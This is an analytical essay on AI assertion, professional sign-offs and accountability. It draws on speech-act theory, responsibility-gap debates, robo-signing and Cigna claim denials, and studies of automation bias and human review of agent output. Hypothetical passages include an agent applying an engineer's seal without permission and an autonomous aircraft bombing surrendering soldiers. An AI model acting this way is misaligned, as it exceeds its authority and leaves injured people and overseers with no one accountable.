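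For a certificate, it is enough for the AI system to act as a proxy, because the reader mainly needs to know who is committed. But a proxy can pass on only a commitment that the person or organization it speaks for is able to make. A police department can assert through a machine that a car was speeding, because the department has the camera's record. If an agent writes "I reviewed these drawings" on behalf of an engineer who didn't, then under the proxy theory the engineer has made a false assertion.

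### Promises to a particular person

A promise creates an obligation to a particular person, which Löhr calls a directed commitment in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you have grounds for complaint that a passer-by doesn't have.

Much of what a promise requires is keeping track of it, which software can do. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) concludes that in workplace group chats, standing, not rank, should decide who can release an agent from a promise. On this view, if an agent promises to send a junior employee the minutes of a meeting, her manager can't cancel the promise merely by being senior. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as a promise to remind a user on Friday when the agent has no reminder tool. An agent that has the tool must still use it to keep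 the promise.

Even if a developer solved both problems, it would still be an open question whether the agent owes anyone anything. Löhr imagines an Amazon home assistant that keeps learning after the customer buys it. If it orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But suppose it promises to buy a new product on release and then doesn't. Löhr thinks Amazon has not broken a promise, because it warned that the assistant would make mistakes while it learned, and neither has anyone else. He would rather extend our idea of responsibility to the machine than conclude that it never made a promise.

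His example supports the simpler conclusion that, if the warning is fair, the customer received a machine's fallible forecast and no promise from anyone. Amazon could turn such forecasts into promises by withdrawing the warning and agreeing to compensate customers when the assistant fails.

### Void acts and insincere ones

J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who pioneered the theory of speech acts, distinguished two ways for them to go wrong. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), a misfire is an attempt that fails, so the act is void. A bigamist who goes through a second wedding ceremony, for example, has not married again. An abuse is an act that takes effect although the speaker was insincere, such as a promise made with no intention of keeping it. Austin's distinction helps to sort the documents that agents might sign:

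| What happens | Result | Who is committed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent accepts a shop's terms within the limits its user set | A good contract | The user |
| An agent signs an affidavit for a witness who never saw it | Misfire | Probably nobody |
| An engineer knowingly seals plans that nobody has reviewed | Abuse | The engineer |
| An agent applies an engineer's seal without permission | Misfire | Nobody, unless the engineer was careless with the seal |
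| An agent seals plans in its own name | Misfire | Nobody |

The contract is valid because the law treats the agent's click as the user's act. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) compares a bot to a hammer, in that builders are responsible for whatever they hit with one. Treating the agent's act as the user's is not enough for an affidavit, because the witness has to make the declaration herself. If she had read the statement, decided to swear to it and told the agent to add her name, a court might accept the signature as hers, as the Justice Department did with the president's autopen. She would still have to take any required oath herself.

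An engineer who seals plans without reviewing them behaves worse than one whose AI agent misuses the seal, but the building's owner is better off in the first case, because a licensed person is answerable for the plans. When the agent misuses the seal, the seal is void and there may be nobody to answer for them. The owner can't tell the two cases apart because the stamp looks the same.

A legislature could fix the misfire in the last row by licensing agents to seal plans, because the act is void only for lack of a licence, but licensing would not fix the engineer's abuse. Austin's two categories leave out the most common kind of AI error. Jeff Hancock's declaration contained invented sources, but it was neither void nor insincere, because he signed it himself and believed it.

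### Outputs that nobody vouches for

Sparrow and Flenady argue from Brandom's account that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for a statement, the statement is not testimony and gives no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap, by analogy with the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not described anything. If the listener acts on the squawk and is wrong, the mistake is the listener's.

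The example also suggests that "worthless" is too strong, because an output that nobody vouches for can still be a reason to investigate, even when it isn't reliable enough to act on without checking. Suppose an anonymous AI agent emails a city to report a cracked bolt on a footbridge. If similar emails have often been right, the city has a good reason to send an inspector, even though nobody vouches for this one. It doesn't yet have a good reason to close the bridge for a month or to certify that the other bolts are sound.

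Sparrow and Flenady think people can vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. But "the machine said so" is only an excuse, and a person who vouches has to explain why the machine deserved trust. It can also be unfair to make people answer for outputs that they never agreed to vouch for and could not check.

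### Certificates that come with their own evidence

An AI system could instead provide reasons that people can check. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes that an AI system should give a flat yes or no on a high-stakes question only if it can produce a certificate of its grounds. Auditors must be able to check the certificate, and the public must be able to challenge it. If the available grounds don't support exactly one answer, the system must return "Undetermined", and it may not quietly drop hard cases from its scope.

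The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical claim requires a construction. For example, to assert that a number with some property exists, one must have a way to produce it. Jülich doesn't think political or legal claims can be proved this way, but he applies the same discipline to the records and findings that support them.

In his example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. A certificate might cite a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms, and a rule that corruption above $500,000 is serious. The citizen could accept the finding and still ask why the threshold is $500,000. The institution that set the threshold has to defend it, since the chatbot only applied it.

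Jülich shows that this approach must leave some questions unanswered. A system that gave a certified yes or no in every case would amount to a method for deciding every case, and no such method is available for many public questions. A statistical guarantee that the system is right 98% of the time can't replace certification, because it doesn't show what supports a particular answer.

Jülich's certificate provides grounds but leaves the responsibility with people. He adds that accepting responsibility doesn't provide grounds. An engineer who seals unreviewed bridge plans, for example, accepts responsibility for them without having grounds. A client who wants to build the bridge needs both grounds and someone who accepts responsibility, and an agent that attaches all its calculations supplies only the grounds.

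### Proofs that need no guarantor

A computer-checked proof is the hardest case for the argument from commitment. A proof checker is a program that accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it makes no difference who found the proof or whether they were honest.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a team then rewrote the whole proof in a form that proof-checking software could verify, finishing in 2014. Readers no longer had to rely on the referees' word, so the second version would have been just as convincing if an AI system had written it.

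Someone still has to vouch for the checker, as Sparrow and Flenady could reply. But the checker's core can be small enough for experts to read, and anyone who doubts the result can run a different checker. A machine's certificate can therefore give readers a reason to trust the result even if the machine can't take responsibility for it, because they can verify it themselves instead of relying on a guarantor.

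People still have to vouch for the link between the proof and the world. A proof that a footbridge can carry its load is about equations, and someone must judge whether those equations describe the actual steel and soil. No proof can establish that a witness saw a blue car, or that a contributor had the right to submit a kernel patch, even if it can show that the patch never writes outside its own memory.

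### What better systems would change

Some objections to machine assertion are about ability, and they are already weakening. One is that a system trained only on text can't understand a word like "red". Williams and Bayne answer that blind people partly understand the word, and that leading models now process images and sound. Another is that chatbots are poor at reasoning about what their listeners know. In the studies Williams and Bayne cite, this ability was brittle, but nothing suggests it must stay that way.

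Making a system more accurate doesn't answer the objection about sanctions, because accuracy doesn't give it interests. A system might acquire interests another way, such as by becoming conscious. But it would be strange, and possibly cruel, to build something that can suffer so that people can punish it for a bad certificate.

Sparrow and Flenady's own reason for denying that machines can be responsible would still apply after almost any improvement in software. They argue that we can make sense of remorse only in beings with faces and bodies that express it, so nothing a machine did could show that it was sorry. They admit that this is controversial, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that people trust remorseful letters from strangers. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suspect that theories of assertion in general are too closely modelled on human beings, and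 think a more abstract theory could cover machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to produce such a theory and show that it was better than the existing ones.

Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, under the new theory an AI system could certify only that it had checked the drawings itself, not that an engineer had.

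## Does accountability require a human signatory?

If present AI systems can't answer for a certificate, someone else must, but it doesn't follow that a person has to sign it. Suppose an engineering firm has an AI agent do the calculations for a city footbridge. The agent leaves the weight of a packed crowd out of one calculation, and an engineer at the firm seals the design without noticing. During a festival a connection gives way, injuring three people and leaving the city with a $3 million repair bill. People will want to know who pays, who explains the mistake and who loses the right to do such work. The engineer's seal seems to settle all three questions, although few engineers could pay the repair bill themselves.

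### What accountability involves

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits an engineer who appears before a licensing board. The board can ask why the calculation left out the crowd, decide that a competent engineer would have noticed the omission, and revoke the licence.

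Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. If the firm published the agent's full log, anyone could see where the error occurred, but nobody would have to defend it. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. Otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Consequences can be informal, such as publicity that ends a career.

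An actor may have to do or suffer several different things, and a machine, a company and a person are not equally able to bear them:

| | AI agent | Company | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability (explaining and justifying) | Can give explanations, but has nothing to lose if they are poor | Yes, through the people it sends | Yes |
| Blame | Not at present, on most accounts | Disputed | Yes, if at fault |
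| Liability to compensate | No, because it owns nothing | Yes, up to its assets and insurance | Yes, but rarely for millions |
| Loss of licence | A regulator could ban its use | Yes, if it needs a registration | Yes |

According to Bovens, most Western countries hold companies liable in civil and even criminal law. But Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that fining a company works only because it hurts people with a stake in it. If they are right, a fine can easily hurt the wrong people, such as shareholders who had never heard of the footbridge.

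Banning an AI agent could protect the public better than striking off an engineer, because every copy of the agent would stop work at once. But a ban on an agent is harder to define than a ban on a person. If the developer released an update the following week, the regulator would have to decide whether the ban covered the new version.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what an autonomous machine does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from ordinary devices. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The argument then goes as follows:

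1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. A manufacturer controls how a machine works by designing it. By specifying its behaviour in a manual, the manufacturer passes control to the operator.
3. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it operates, so the manual no longer specifies its behaviour.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it does.
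5. When such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up learning machines, which was unrealistic, or face this gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reached the stricter conclusion that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not control what it learned, its commander did not choose the target, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer.

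Requiring a human to approve each decision may not remove the problem. Matthias considered this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, and objected that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the program. His objection is less convincing for bridges, because an engineer may be able to check in three days a design that would take a month to produce. Sparrow's doubts apply more widely. He accepted that human approval would help for a while, but expected combat to become too fast for it. He also pointed out that a pilot who approves a strike may be relying on an AI system to identify the target. The engineer is in the same position if the agent chose the loads and the engineer saw only the result.

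### Did nobody have enough control?

The weakest step in Matthias's argument is the inference from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of control. As *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, negligence depends on whether someone could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The engineering firm could foresee that the agent would sometimes get a load wrong, though it couldn't predict that the agent would omit the crowd load on this bridge. It could also have tested the agent, restricted its tasks or compared its results with those of another program.

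The developer's position is similar. A European Union directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer will therefore find it hard to argue that it isn't responsible for a product because the product learned after sale.

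Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to carry on as if the death had nothing to do with him, and the child's parents can reasonably demand that he explain what happened and what care he took. On Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty. This differs from strict liability, under which taking care is no defence, because a driver who shows that he took care has answered the parents, who then have no grounds to blame him.

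By this standard, the agent's developers, the partner who bought the software, the engineer and perhaps the city's own reviewer all owe the injured people an explanation. In practice, each may blame the others, as could happen with Utah's automated prescription renewals. Outsiders can't tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A signature reduces this problem by settling in advance who has to answer first. That is a good reason to have a signatory, but the signatory may not be the only person at fault, or even the main one.

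Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the disagreement partly to a dispute that predates AI, about how much reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude matter in holding people responsible. The city can ask for $3 million without settling that dispute, because compensation doesn't depend on whether anyone deserves resentment.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

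Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of high rank could close Sparrow's gap by accepting "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. They compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew's actions as part of the job. The person must accept the responsibility knowingly and freely, and would then have a strong motive to make sure the machines behave properly. If nobody is willing to accept it, the army should not deploy the machines.

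They describe this as "vouching for" the machines, which is close to what a person does by signing. An engineering firm could use the same test. If none of its engineers will seal the agent's design, the firm should find out why before building anything.

A person's agreement to take the blame can guarantee an explanation and compensation, but it can't make that person guilty. A mother who promises to pay for any window her son breaks owes the neighbours money when he breaks one, but she didn't break it. Likewise, a commander who took every reasonable precaution does not deserve punishment for a robot's war crime, whatever the commander signed.

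A professional seal is better than an open-ended promise to accept liability because it also certifies that the engineer directed the work. An engineer who seals a bridge design without directing the work is at fault even if the bridge never fails. But a licensing board has little reason to punish an engineer who did everything the seal implies and still missed an error that other careful engineers would have missed.

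### Are some gaps acceptable?

Danaher (2022) thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap (*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*). A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients will wrong or fail someone whatever she does, and may carry that burden for years. Letting a machine decide could spare her the burden, but only if people don't then hold her responsible for the machine's choice.

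Leaving out a crowd load is not a tragic choice, because the calculation has a right answer that someone should have found. Danaher's article is more useful here for separating gaps that are often confused: having nobody to blame (a culpability gap), nobody to give a public account (an accountability gap) or nobody to pay (a compensation gap). *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap need not be a problem, which seems right for blame. When everyone took reasonable care, we should expect to have nobody to blame. It would be much worse if nobody investigated or paid.

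New Zealand separates compensating injured people from disciplining those at fault. Since 1974 a public scheme has covered people injured in accidents regardless of fault, and they generally can't sue for compensation. Professional bodies can still discipline a careless practitioner. Under such a scheme, the three people injured on the footbridge would receive help no matter who had signed the drawings, but the city would still need someone to pay for the repairs.

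### When the signer takes the blame for the system

A signature can also put too much of the blame on the person who signed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person in an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This shields the technology and its designers from blame.

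One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. News reports blamed human error, and the operators had made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had put off dealing with a blockage that had caused trouble for weeks.

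Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators later found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

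The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had removed a system that might have compensated for a lapse. An engineering firm could do something similar by paying an engineer to seal 40 of an agent's designs a day. If a bridge failed, the firm could point to the seal, and the licensing board could bar the engineer from practice, but this would not change the other designs.

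### When is it fair to blame the signer?

It is fair to blame someone for an error they signed off on only if they had the knowledge, time and power to do something about it.

The engineer needs to know enough to judge the work, which takes both training and access to the information behind it. For the footbridge, that means seeing the loads the agent assumed and knowing which mistakes it tends to make. If the firm's tests showed that the agent often leaves out crowd loads and nobody told the engineer, most of the fault lies with the firm.

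The engineer must have enough time to do the checks they sign for. An hour may be enough to check one connection but not a whole bridge. An employer that sets a quota should be able to show that a competent person could meet it honestly.

The engineer must be able to withhold the seal, and withholding it must stop the work. An engineer who would lose their job for refusing is less free to refuse than the form implies. In Champagne and Tonkens's scheme, someone who forces another person to accept responsibility takes on that responsibility, and the same could apply to an employer who demands a signature.

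A signer isn't always excused when one of these conditions is unmet. If an engineer has only an hour to review a bridge and could safely refuse to seal it, but seals it anyway, the engineer is to blame for a false certificate, and the firm shares the blame for allowing only an hour. The engineers in the Hyatt Regency case had authority over the connections but left them to someone else, so they were not a crumple zone either.

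Meeting all three conditions makes blame fair, but it doesn't guarantee that the engineer will catch the error.

### Making the company pay

The simplest alternative to a human signatory is to hold the engineering firm liable. The city doesn't have to work out which employee made the mistake, and the firm usually has more money than any of them. The firm also chooses the software and sets the deadlines, so it can do more to prevent the next error.

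The standard of liability matters more than whose name is on the drawings. American courts usually hold engineers and their firms liable only for negligence. If the firm had tested the agent thoroughly and an engineer had checked the design carefully, the firm might owe the city nothing unless its contract promised more. The city would then bear the cost of a mistake it could not have prevented. Strict liability would put that cost on the firm.

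*Law at the Speed of AI* describes strict liability for people who deploy agents as an open legal question. It warns that strict liability could discourage them from using agents at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk. This warning may be too pessimistic for engineering, where firms already buy professional insurance. Insurance also gives injured people a better chance of compensation if the firm goes bankrupt.

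Insurers could also do some of a regulator's work, for example by charging more for an agent with a poor record or refusing to cover unchecked designs. But insurance relies on errors being fairly independent, and a fault in a popular agent could affect thousands of bridges in the same year. In late 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. If such exclusions spread, a firm with a human signatory and an insurance policy could still be unable to pay damages.

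### Registered agents and A-corps

Victims can make a company pay only if they know which company to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public registry in which each agent is a "legal object" tied to one or more identified people or companies. Software would check the agent's authority each time the agent acted, and the responsible person could revoke that authority. Registration would not give the agent rights or duties of its own, just as a number plate helps a crash victim find the car's owner without making the car liable.

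Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to act more directly on AI systems. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own but AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Only acts performed with its digital credential would count as its own, so each could be traced to a human owner, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

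Arbel and colleagues also think that A-corps would make AI agents behave better. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal. If an A-corp had to pay damages for a bad bridge, the agents running it would have less of both, so they would have a reason to check the next calculation. A-corps that gave control to careless agents would tend to run out of money. This argument doesn't require an agent to be conscious or to suffer. It is a good answer to the worry that nothing can deter a machine, but not to Sparrow's worry about blame, since a fine would only be an obstacle to the agent's plans.

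An A-corp might also be unable to pay for the damage it causes. One with $50,000 in the bank could certify a $3 million bridge, go bankrupt when the bridge failed and leave the city with almost nothing. Its owners might then start another. Legislators could require A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance, but the city would then be relying on the capital or the insurer for compensation, as it could with a human firm.

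### States that rule out AI personhood

Some proposals would make the AI system a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Commission did not take up the idea. The philosopher Christian List has argued that some AI systems may resemble group agents, such as companies, closely enough to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, as Danaher recounts.

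Several American states have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024, then agreed in 2025 to let software renew prescriptions. The two Utah policies are compatible because a state can let software do a job without making it accountable for the result.

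These laws might not prohibit an A-corp, since the legal person would be the corporation and not the AI systems running it. A court could still see the arrangement as a way around the law. Ordinary company law is a clearer obstacle because Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further than existing state laws by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

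### Who answers for the footbridge?

The alternatives differ most in who has to explain the error and who can lose the right to practise:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who explains | Who loses the right to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer seals the design | Mostly the firm and its insurer, if someone was negligent | The engineer | The engineer |
| The firm is strictly liable, with no signatory | The firm and its insurer | Whoever the firm sends | The firm, if it needs a registration |
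| Insurance alone | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Possibly nobody | Nobody, though the insurer may refuse further cover |
| A registered agent | The person or company it is tied to | The same person or company, using the agent's records | The agent, if the regulator can identify its copies |
| An A-corp | The A-corp, and perhaps its owners | Its AI managers and perhaps its owners | The A-corp, though its owners may start another |
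| AI personhood | The AI system, if it has assets | The AI system | The AI system, if the regulator can identify its copies |

The city doesn't need a human signatory to get its money. It would be better off with a strictly liable firm that must carry enough insurance. Making the agent a legal person would add little, because someone would still have to supply its assets.

It is harder to get an explanation for an error without a named person. A firm can send a lawyer who knows nothing about the design, and an agent's stated reasons may not be what led to the error. An engineer who chose the type of bridge can explain that choice, and a licensing board can ask whether it was reasonable. The board can also revoke the engineer's licence, which can't be replaced by setting up a new company.

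For the footbridge, the firm should be liable for the whole design, and the engineer should answer for the decisions they made and the checks they claimed to have done. If the firm wanted to do without the seal, the city could reasonably insist that the firm name someone who must answer the board's questions and can stop the design, which is most of a signatory's job.

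## Does a human signature show that a human judged?

An engineer who signs off on a footbridge design can answer the licensing board's questions about it only if they reviewed it. Rules that reserve a sign-off for people assume that the signer did this review, but people can sign without doing it. Without needing AI agents, an American mortgage company and an American health insurer both had employees sign thousands of documents a month without reviewing them.

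### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take back a house. The lender often proves its case with an affidavit, in which an employee swears from personal knowledge to what the borrower owes. Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a Maine homeowner for free, questioned him under oath. According to ProPublica, Stephan testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, possibly 10,000, and that neither he nor his team had verified the information in them. At 10,000 a month, he would have had about a minute for each document, even if he did nothing else at work.

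Cox then told the court, in a filing that emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?* quotes, that Stephan had claimed in the affidavits to have personal knowledge of the facts and custody of the loan documents but had neither. The notary's statement that Stephan had appeared in person was also untrue. Many of the borrowers had probably missed their payments, so the affidavits may often have been right about the debt. But Stephan had no basis for swearing to them, and a court that accepted one could not tell a correct debt from a wrong one.

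The practice became known as robo-signing. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes similar testimony from people who signed for J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo. GMAC's parent company halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. The attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

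The courts were milder. In the Maine case, the judge set aside an earlier ruling for the lender, found bad faith and awarded the homeowner her legal costs. The state's highest court condemned the practice in 2011 but did not require the judge to hold the lender in contempt. Lorraine Brown of the document company DocX received the best-known prison sentence, five years, but her scheme involved staff signing other people's names, whereas Stephan had signed his own. ProPublica later found that GMAC kept using documents with his signature after the scandal.

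### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a program called PXDX to compare each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. If they didn't match, a Cigna doctor could refuse the claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused about 60,000 in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at the average speed.

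A former Cigna doctor described refusing claims as "click and submit" and said that 50 took ten seconds, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Cigna members filed a class action arguing that the company had broken California's rules on fair review. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna defended the program as a way to verify coding. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

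Cigna's defence makes the doctor's role harder to explain. If comparing two codes is enough to settle a claim, the company could refuse it in its own name and tell the patient that a code didn't match. If the claim needs a medical opinion, a doctor can't form one in 1.2 seconds. The refusals presented a billing check as a doctor's judgement, which made patients less likely to dispute them.

Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee pointed out that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These were different plans and a different kind of refusal, and patients are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for PXDX could be much lower. The figures do show that many of a large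 insurer's refusals can be overturned on appeal.

### Two hundred sign-offs in a day

Employers who put an AI agent ahead of a human reviewer can unintentionally create the same problem. Suppose an agent prepares 200 decisions a day for one person to approve in eight hours. That leaves 144 seconds for each decision, with no breaks. If a real review takes ten minutes, the reviewer can review 48 decisions and signs the other 152, or 76%, without a real review. Reviewing all 200 would take more than 33 hours of work a day, or about four full-time reviewers and one part-time reviewer.

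A reviewer who opens only 48 of the 200 decisions, chosen at random, will usually miss most of the errors, however skilled they are. If four decisions are wrong, the reviewer will catch about one on average, even if they spot every error in the cases they open. They would do much better if the software could identify the doubtful cases and put those first. That would be a sensible use of the reviewer's limited time, but a signature saying "I reviewed this decision" would still be false for the 152 cases that nobody opened.

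The reviewer could instead spend 144 seconds on every decision. That might be enough time to notice a missing page or an absurd total, but not to find an error that looks plausible, and language models produce many of those.

### Radiologists who saw the wrong answer first

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may miss a machine's mistake, because the machine's answer influences their own. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked, after seeing a category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggested categories themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

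| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group fully or partly followed wrong suggestions more than half the time. The suggestions alone were right for 28 of the 40 test images, or 70%. Overall, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right roughly 62% of the time and the very experienced ones roughly 71%. In this experiment, the less experienced radiologists made the results slightly worse because they corrected few of the wrong suggestions and changed some of the right ones.

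Hospitals are unlikely to see these exact numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. Users would also lose trust fairly soon in a system that was wrong in 30% of cases.

In a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the scans unremarkable without the markings and only 23.3% with them. For very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% both times. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, and Dratsch's larger study suggests that they aren't.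 But experience helped in both studies, which is a reason to worry about employers who give the checking to their most junior staff.

Having people explain less and check more can help only if checking is feasible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that showing the software's reasons does not reliably help, and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

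### Reviewing an agent's work

A radiologist judges one suggestion about one image, but someone who reviews an agent's work may have to judge a finished program, or a conclusion that rests on 60 steps across a dozen websites. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's output was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a silent defect, meaning that it appeared to work but was wrong. The researchers recorded what people did and where they looked, and asked how confident they felt.

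People were often very confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran general checks that would have passed whether or not the defect was there. Others produced evidence of the defect and misread it. Their logs would have shown real activity, so an employer who required reviewers to "test the output" might have accepted reviews that missed the defects.

A better display doesn't necessarily make human review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. At work, a display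 like this could make matters worse if a manager responded to the faster reviews by raising the quota.

AI help does not always mislead the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because it was unsure of the answer. The AI model was wrong on 76 of them. When people saw the model's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, where human judgment was most needed, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance. Seeing two answers may have kept people from being misled by prompting them to compare the answers rather than simply agree with one.

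Most research on human review predates agents that work for hours unsupervised. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people often assume the findings carry over from single suggestions to long chains of actions, though researchers have rarely tested this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch an agent's errors and that people need to supervise while the agent works. If so, a signature at the end comes too late. Engineering boards similarly hold that reviewing finished drawings does not count as responsible charge.

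### When a company doubled its code

The best evidence from an actual workplace comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. By the end of the study, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

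The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

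Nearly all of the fall in human review was therefore in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Because there were more reviewers, they probably wrote more comments in total than in 2025, but these were spread over three times as many changes.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Developers also weren't more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. These results count against the prediction that quality would collapse once people stopped reading everything. Some of the missing human reviews had probably never done much good, but the results don't show that this was true of all of them.

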